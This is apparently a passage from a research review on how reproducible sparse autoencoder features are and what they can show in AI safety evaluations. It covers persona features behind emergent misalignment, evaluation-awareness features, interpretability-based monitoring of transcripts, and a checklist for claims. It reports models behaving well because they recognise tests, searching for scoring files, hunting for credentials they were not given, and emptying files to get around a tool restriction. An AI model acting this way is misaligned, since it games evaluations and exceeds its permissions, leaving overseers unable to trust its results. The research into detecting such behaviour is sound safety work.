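The objection about shared mistakes applies to neurons too. Two researchers who study the same model will always find the same neurons because neither has to train anything, so their agreement isn't evidence that neurons are the right units. Neuron labels, like SAE labels, can also change with the text used to write them. Feedforward neurons don't include what attention layers add to the residual stream, but an SAE trained on the residual stream can capture it.

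## What should be shown before a feature supports a safety claim?

AI developers already use SAE features when they check their most capable models for dangerous behaviour, and usually describe only one SAE. Whether one SAE is enough depends on the claim. A feature that reliably picks out bad behaviour in new examples is useful even if no other run would find it. A claim that a model has no feature for deception is much harder to support, because a single training run may have missed that feature.

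### How developers have used features

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI studied why a model trained on bad advice about one narrow subject starts giving malicious answers about others. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and on bad advice in eight subjects, such as health and car maintenance. They ranked the 2.1 million latents of an SAE by how much their activation on 44 test prompts rose after fine-tuning, then steered the model with the top ones. Adding the decoder vector of latent 10 made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and subtracting it suppressed such answers in the fine-tuned models. They named latent 10 the "toxic persona" feature and proposed using such features as an early warning of misalignment.

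For each subject, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned several copies of GPT-4o with different seeds, but their main text describes only one SAE and leaves its training details to an appendix. The feature responded consistently across misaligned models, but this doesn't show that another SAE would contain it.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025), which describes the model's pre-release tests, used features to study evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves well only because it recognises tests, its results will overstate how well it behaves outside them. Anthropic trained an SAE on one snapshot of the model and compared feature activations from early and late in the final stage of training. On tests of misbehaviour, features for fake, fictional and machine-generated content were among those that strengthened most.

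Anthropic then inhibited these features by steering against them in 100 scenarios designed to elicit misaligned actions. Without steering, the model took no misaligned actions, and in over 80% of cases its output mentioned that it might be in a test. Inhibiting each feature reduced such remarks, and inhibiting some features raised the rate of misaligned actions, to 8–9% at most.

Anthropic used features on a larger scale for Claude Mythos Preview, as the model's April 2026 system card describes. During training, a pipeline flagged transcripts in which a feature for deception, unsafe behaviour or another listed concept reached the 99th percentile of a reference set. Claude grouped the flagged transcripts, and people read the most worrying groups. In one of them, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched for files about how its task would be scored.

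Anthropic's account of the Sonnet 4.5 investigation doesn't give the seed or training budget, and it mentions no repeat run. The description of methods for Mythos Preview also omits the seed and budget. For Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic did check that reconstruction error and sparsity stayed stable when it applied the SAE to other snapshots. That is a sensible check on whether the SAE still works, but reconstruction hardly depends on which features a run has learned.

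### Claims that a feature exists

The weakest version of this claim is that some direction in a model's activations tracks a concept. A researcher can test that on new text, and the result doesn't depend on how they found the direction, so the random seed affects only whether they find it.

Claiming that the language model has learned a concept and uses it as a unit takes more evidence than a good label, because latents in networks with random weights can also get good labels. It is more informative to check whether the latent reappears in other runs and to compare the results with those from a copy of the model with random weights. The training budget matters too, because a latent from a short run can mean something quite different from its best match in a longer one.

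Even a well-established feature may have little bearing on safety. Templeton and colleagues found features for lying and power-seeking in Claude 3 Sonnet, but warned against concluding much from the existence of these features. A model trained on text about lies will represent them, which is different from being able to lie or actually lying.

### Claims that a feature causes a behaviour

Steering tests a vector directly, so if adding the toxic persona vector makes GPT-4o malicious, that result holds even if no other SAE finds the vector. The seed matters more when researchers also claim that this feature is the main cause, or that the concept in its label produces the effect.

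A researcher can't steer with every latent in a dictionary of 2 million, so most latents never get a causal test. Ranking them by change in activation can miss important ones, because the latents that change most need not cause the behaviour. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, instead estimate how much each latent contributed to a particular answer. For a token with activation $a$, average activation $\bar a$ and decoder vector $d_i$, the estimate is

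$$\delta_i = -(g\cdot d_i)\,\big((a-\bar a)\cdot d_i\big),$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the loss on the answer with respect to the activation. The second factor is how far the activation along $d_i$ is from its average, and the first is how much a small change in that direction would lower the loss. The product approximates how much worse the model would predict the answer if the activation along $d_i$ went back to its average. It takes far less compute than a separate run of the model for each latent, but it's inaccurate if the gradient changes much over that distance.

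For each latent, they took the score for a bad answer to a prompt, subtracted the score for a harmless answer to the same prompt, and averaged the difference over many such pairs. They then steered with the 100 highest-scoring latents. This group contained more latents that changed the behaviour than the group of 100 whose activation had changed most. One latent, which they call "provocative", ranked first in two studies. Steering with it raised broad misalignment by 53% in one study and undesirable agreement with users' beliefs by 40% in the other.

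Dupre la Tour and Mossing don't mention repeating this ranking with another SAE. Their formula scores a latent using only its decoder vector, so a latent with nearly the same decoder vector in another SAE would get nearly the same score, even if its encoder were different. The ranking could change a lot if the other SAE had no such vector.

Looking for latents that become less active can also help. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes an "assistant persona" latent whose activation fell more than any other's in misaligned models. Steering with it restored good behaviour better than steering with any other latent, and brought the misalignment score below 1%.

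It is harder to show that the labelled concept produces the effect. Anthropic considered whether its evaluation-awareness vectors also contained something about ethical behaviour, in which case inhibiting them would directly make the model behave worse. It thought this unlikely, because neither the examples that activate the features nor the prompts behind its other vectors referred to good or bad conduct. Training dictionaries with several seeds would help, because each dictionary would probably mix concepts differently. If the matching latents all have the same effect, an accidental mixture is less likely to be the cause. But concepts that usually occur together in text could be mixed in every run.

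Anthropic also ran a check that doesn't require a second SAE. It made four vectors by subtracting the model's activations on one short prompt from its activations on another. For example, it subtracted activations on a statement that a scenario is real from activations on a statement that it is fictional. Inhibiting the four vectors also reduced talk of being tested, and in longer conversations, inhibiting at least two of them, including the fictional-versus-real vector, increased several kinds of worrying behaviour. These vectors don't depend on an SAE's seed or training budget. Their agreement with the SAE features is arguably better evidence than agreement between two SAEs trained with different seeds, because both SAEs would rely on the same assumptions.

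As a control, Anthropic steered with ten random features at the same strength, and none of them produced a misaligned action in the 100 scenarios. This makes it unlikely that just any disturbance of that size would cause misaligned actions. But even if 26% of all features could cause them, ten random features would all fail to about 5% of the time. Testing a few dozen random features would be more convincing.

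The effect of steering can also depend on its strength. Anthropic studied an episode in which Mythos Preview searched for login credentials it had not been given. Subtracting an "unsafe and risky code" feature reduced the searching, as expected, because the model then used ordinary methods. Adding the feature also reduced it, because the model recognized the danger and refused. In some other settings, moderate steering increased bad behaviour and stronger steering reduced it. A test at a single strength could therefore give the wrong sign for a feature's effect, and matching features from two seeds could seem to have different effects if each were tested at only one strength.

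### Claims that a feature works as a detector

Seed and budget matter least for a detector. A developer can hold the SAE, the latent and the threshold fixed, then measure how often the detector is right on behaviour that wasn't used to choose them. If the detector works, it doesn't matter that another run would have produced a different latent. The developer needs to repeat the test only after retraining the SAE or changing the language model.

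A feature that strongly affects behaviour may still be a poor detector. Anthropic took ten samples from each of its 100 scenarios and tested whether four of the evaluation-awareness features could separate misaligned responses from good ones in which the model hadn't mentioned a test. The features did slightly better than chance, and Anthropic stresses that they explain little of the variation. One of the four was the "fake or suspicious content" feature, and inhibiting it had some of the strongest effects on behaviour.

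Held-out tests are especially important when researchers choose a latent from a huge dictionary. Suppose they compare nine misaligned models with nine ordinary ones. A latent unrelated to misalignment has a 1 in 48,620 chance of being more active in all nine misaligned models than in any ordinary one. With 2.1 million such latents, all of them active, about 43 would separate the two groups perfectly by chance. The toxic persona feature has more support than separation alone, because steering with it also works and it sometimes revealed misalignment before sampled answers did.

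The monitoring of Mythos Preview was closer to a search than to a validated detector. Each feature's threshold was set to flag about 1% of ordinary transcripts. Fifty features firing independently would together flag about 40% of them, so it makes sense that Anthropic filtered the results heavily. Reading flagged transcripts reveals false alarms but not the episodes the features missed. To estimate how many were missed, someone would have to read a random sample of unflagged transcripts. If 300 of them contained no bad behaviour, the rate among unflagged transcripts would probably be below 1%.

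### Claims that a feature is absent

Anthropic found no features related to deception or secrecy among those that changed during Sonnet 4.5's training. It reported this as weak evidence against sophisticated strategic deception and called the experiments "far from airtight". The caution is justified even without considering seeds, because the search compared an early snapshot with the final model and would have missed a deception feature that was equally active in both.

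The evidence needed depends on whether a feature is inactive or missing from the dictionary. If a dictionary contains a latent that fires reliably on known examples of deception, and that latent doesn't fire on a new transcript, this is some evidence that the transcript contains no deception. Held-out tests can support using the latent as a detector in this way. If the dictionary has no such latent, we need evidence about whether the model lacks the feature or the SAE failed to learn it.

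More runs can help to answer that. Suppose the feature is real and appears in a share $p$ of independent runs. The chance that $n$ runs all miss it is

$$(1-p)^n.$$

If a feature appears in a quarter of runs, it takes eleven runs to bring the chance of missing it below 5%. The chance is 5.6% with ten runs and 4.2% with eleven. The number of runs needed rises quickly for rarer features.

| Share of runs that contain the feature | Runs needed for a chance below 5% of missing it |
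|---|---|
| 75% | 3 |
| 50% | 5 |
| 25% | 11 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

Even a very large experiment leaves some doubt about how often a feature recurs. In the experiments of Gerasimov and colleagues, some latents from one SAE didn't reappear in any of 95 others. Such a feature could still occur in about 3% of runs, because a feature that common would be absent from all 95 about 5% of the time.

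Nobody knows $p$ for a feature that nobody has found, and the rate of a typical latent is a poor guide to it, because features that appear in most runs are over-represented in any one dictionary. In the GPT-2 dictionaries, about 1,600 of the 16,384 latents reappeared in at most 5% of other runs. A feature with a rate of 5% or less adds at most 0.05 latents to the average dictionary, so supplying 1,600 to every run would take at least 32,000 distinct features, about twice as many as the dictionary can hold. Many of these features may be trivial spelling patterns or alternative descriptions of the same region of activation space, but any one run clearly misses a large number of them.

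The calculation also assumes a fixed training budget for each run. A longer run may be more likely to contain the feature, and the size of that increase determines whether extra tokens should go into longer runs or more seeds. Suppose that ten times the budget raises a feature's rate from 10% to 40%. Six long runs would then be enough, but they would use as many tokens as 60 short runs, and 29 short runs would also be enough. If short runs find the feature only 2% of the time, 149 of them would be needed, so the long runs would be the better choice. A developer can estimate this trade-off for known features of a similar kind before deciding.

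More runs won't find a feature that the experiment's setup prevents every SAE from learning. The runs normally share a layer, a width, a sparsity rule and a text collection, any of which could exclude the feature. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* reports 200 runs across ten settings on artificial data with 256 features. The SAEs had almost no reconstruction error, but they found only 215 of 51,200 possible matches (0.42%), counting a match as a cosine above 0.95. No run recovered all 256 features, and 156 runs recovered none. If every feature had the same 0.42% chance of being found in each run, finding a particular one with 95% confidence would take about 700 runs. Some features may have had no chance at all, and the reconstruction error would not have revealed this.

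A better way to test whether a concept is absent is to start with known examples of it. Researchers can collect cases in which a model is known to deceive, perhaps because they trained it to, and check whether any latent in the dictionary responds. The pipeline for Mythos Preview similarly used contrasting pairs of examples to find latents for listed concepts. If no latent responds clearly to known deception, the dictionary can't support a claim that deception is absent elsewhere. A clear response would also show researchers roughly how sensitive their search is.

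That sensitivity determines how much evidence a negative result provides. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a model engages in strategic deception. If a search that would catch it half the time finds nothing, their estimate should fall to about 5%. If the search would catch it 95% of the time, the estimate should fall to about 0.6%. If the sensitivity is unknown, there is no good way to decide how far to lower the estimate.

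### Proposed standards

Song and colleagues argue that consistency across runs should be an essential criterion for evaluating SAEs. They point out that people who use SAE features for steering, unlearning or removing bias assume that those features are well defined, usually without checking. They also argue that when an AI company trains an SAE on private data, outsiders can't check its features against that data, so evidence that a feature recurs across runs gives them more reason to trust it.

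PW-MCC is an average over the whole dictionary. It's a reasonable way to compare training methods, but a safety claim usually rests on a few latents, and a dictionary that scores 0.80 can still contain thousands of latents that no other run would find. How often the latents behind the claim reappear in other runs is more relevant.

Ghosh and colleagues recommend choosing the training budget to suit the use. Training on much less data than usual is often enough for good reconstruction or benchmark scores. Anyone who treats individual latents as "scientific objects" should check explicitly whether those latents are reproducible. By this standard, the toxic persona and evaluation-awareness features need such a check, at least if the claim is about the features themselves and not just their effects.

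The workshop study *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* argues for reporting four measures together: reconstruction, decoder similarity relative to random dictionaries, agreement between activations on held-out text, and performance on a test against known features or a practical task. This is useful because a sparse autoencoder can do well on any one of these measures and badly on another.

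*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a broader review of interpretability, proposes a framework with five dimensions for evaluating claims about a model's mechanisms. It lists false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding as one risk of using interpretability for safety.

Random baselines are useful for judging reconstruction as well as matching scores. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies SAEs to numerical summaries of places on Earth and compares each result with an SAE whose decoder vectors stay random. On one dataset, choosing 16 of 1,024 random vectors for each place explained 78% of the variance, more than the 70% explained by the 16 directions in which the data vary most. Much of a learned dictionary's apparent success can therefore come from being able to choose among many vectors.

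### A checklist by type of claim

The checklist below draws on these proposals and on the problems found in the seed and budget experiments. None of the proposals takes this form, and the grades are a matter of judgement.

| Check | The feature exists | It causes a behaviour | It detects a behaviour | The feature is absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test on new examples | Essential | Essential | Essential | Essential, with known cases of the concept |
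| Chance baseline | Essential | Essential, with random latents at equal strength | Essential, with random latents and simple classifiers | Essential for any matching score |
| Causal test | Optional | Essential, at several strengths | Optional | Optional |
| Several seeds | Essential if the claim is that the feature is a unit of the model | Useful | Needed only if the SAE will change | Essential, usually eleven or more |
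| Activation agreement between seeds | Essential when comparing seeds | Useful | Needed only if the SAE will change | Essential when comparing seeds |
| Budget curve | Useful | Useful | Optional | Essential |
| Count of live latents | Optional | Optional | Optional | Essential |
| Random-model control | Essential if the claim is that the model learned the feature | Optional | Optional | Optional |

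The budget curve comes from training sparse autoencoders at three or more budgets and shows whether the features in question have stopped changing. For a claim that some kind of feature is absent, the curve also shows whether new features of that kind are still appearing at the largest budget, which would mean the search isn't finished.

The number of live latents matters for a claim that a feature is absent, because a search of the dictionary covers only live latents. When someone moves a detector from one SAE to another, activation agreement matters because a latent matched by decoder similarity alone may fire at the wrong times.

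The random-model control matters less for causal claims because a network with random weights has no sensible behaviour to change. Steering the trained model at least shows that the vector affects its behaviour.

### Judging SAEs by their results

There is a good case that most of this checklist is unnecessary for everyday use. Paulo and Belrose, whose experiments did much to reveal the differences between seeds, still recommend viewing an SAE's features as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations, and feature discovery as a search for useful ways to divide them up. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) similarly describes SAE features as "practical tools for investigating model behavior".

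On this view, researchers use an SAE to form hypotheses and confirm them with other evidence. In the search for scoring files, for example, a feature led researchers to the transcript, but anyone who reads it can see what the model did. Wang and colleagues found that training a misaligned model on a few hundred harmless examples made it behave well again, a result that doesn't depend on an SAE. If a different seed would have led to the same discoveries through different latents, or to other, equally useful discoveries, it's hard to see what harm the instability does.

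This argument is convincing for leads that people can check by other means, but it's weaker when the feature's label is itself the evidence. Anthropic describes an episode in which Mythos Preview had no tool for deleting files and emptied them instead, while a "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" feature was active. The system card raises the concern that training on such episodes could teach the model to ignore restrictions that it internally represents as morally wrong. The transcript shows that the model emptied the files, but the claim that it represented this as wrong depends on one latent and its label. It would be worth checking that claim with a sparse autoencoder trained from a second seed, or with a second label written from different examples.

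The pragmatic argument also doesn't support claims of absence. A tool that makes useful discoveries may still miss most of what is there, and its successes can't be used to estimate how much it misses.

The other objection is the amount of compute required. According to Templeton and colleagues, the compute for training an SAE grows with the number of features multiplied by the number of training steps, and eleven runs of the largest dictionary would take eleven times as much compute as one. This is a lot to ask of a developer whose first run was already limited by compute.

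Some of this compute is avoidable, though. Several SAEs can train on the same stream of activations, so the language model has to process the text only once. The runs then share their data order, which probably makes them agree more. Smaller runs would also help. A run with an eighth of the width and a quarter of the steps takes 1/32 of the compute of a full run, so eleven would take about a third. They would miss many rare features that the full dictionary contains, so they couldn't support a claim that a feature is absent, but they could show whether a more common feature recurs.

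Claims about a few latents can be checked with even less compute. A classifier can estimate from a single run which latents are likely to recur, and vectors made from contrasting prompts can confirm a causal result without another SAE. With almost no extra work, developers could use system cards to report the seed, the training budget, the share of live latents and how many SAEs they trained before choosing one. The number of SAEs matters because a striking feature is less surprising if it comes from the best of ten.
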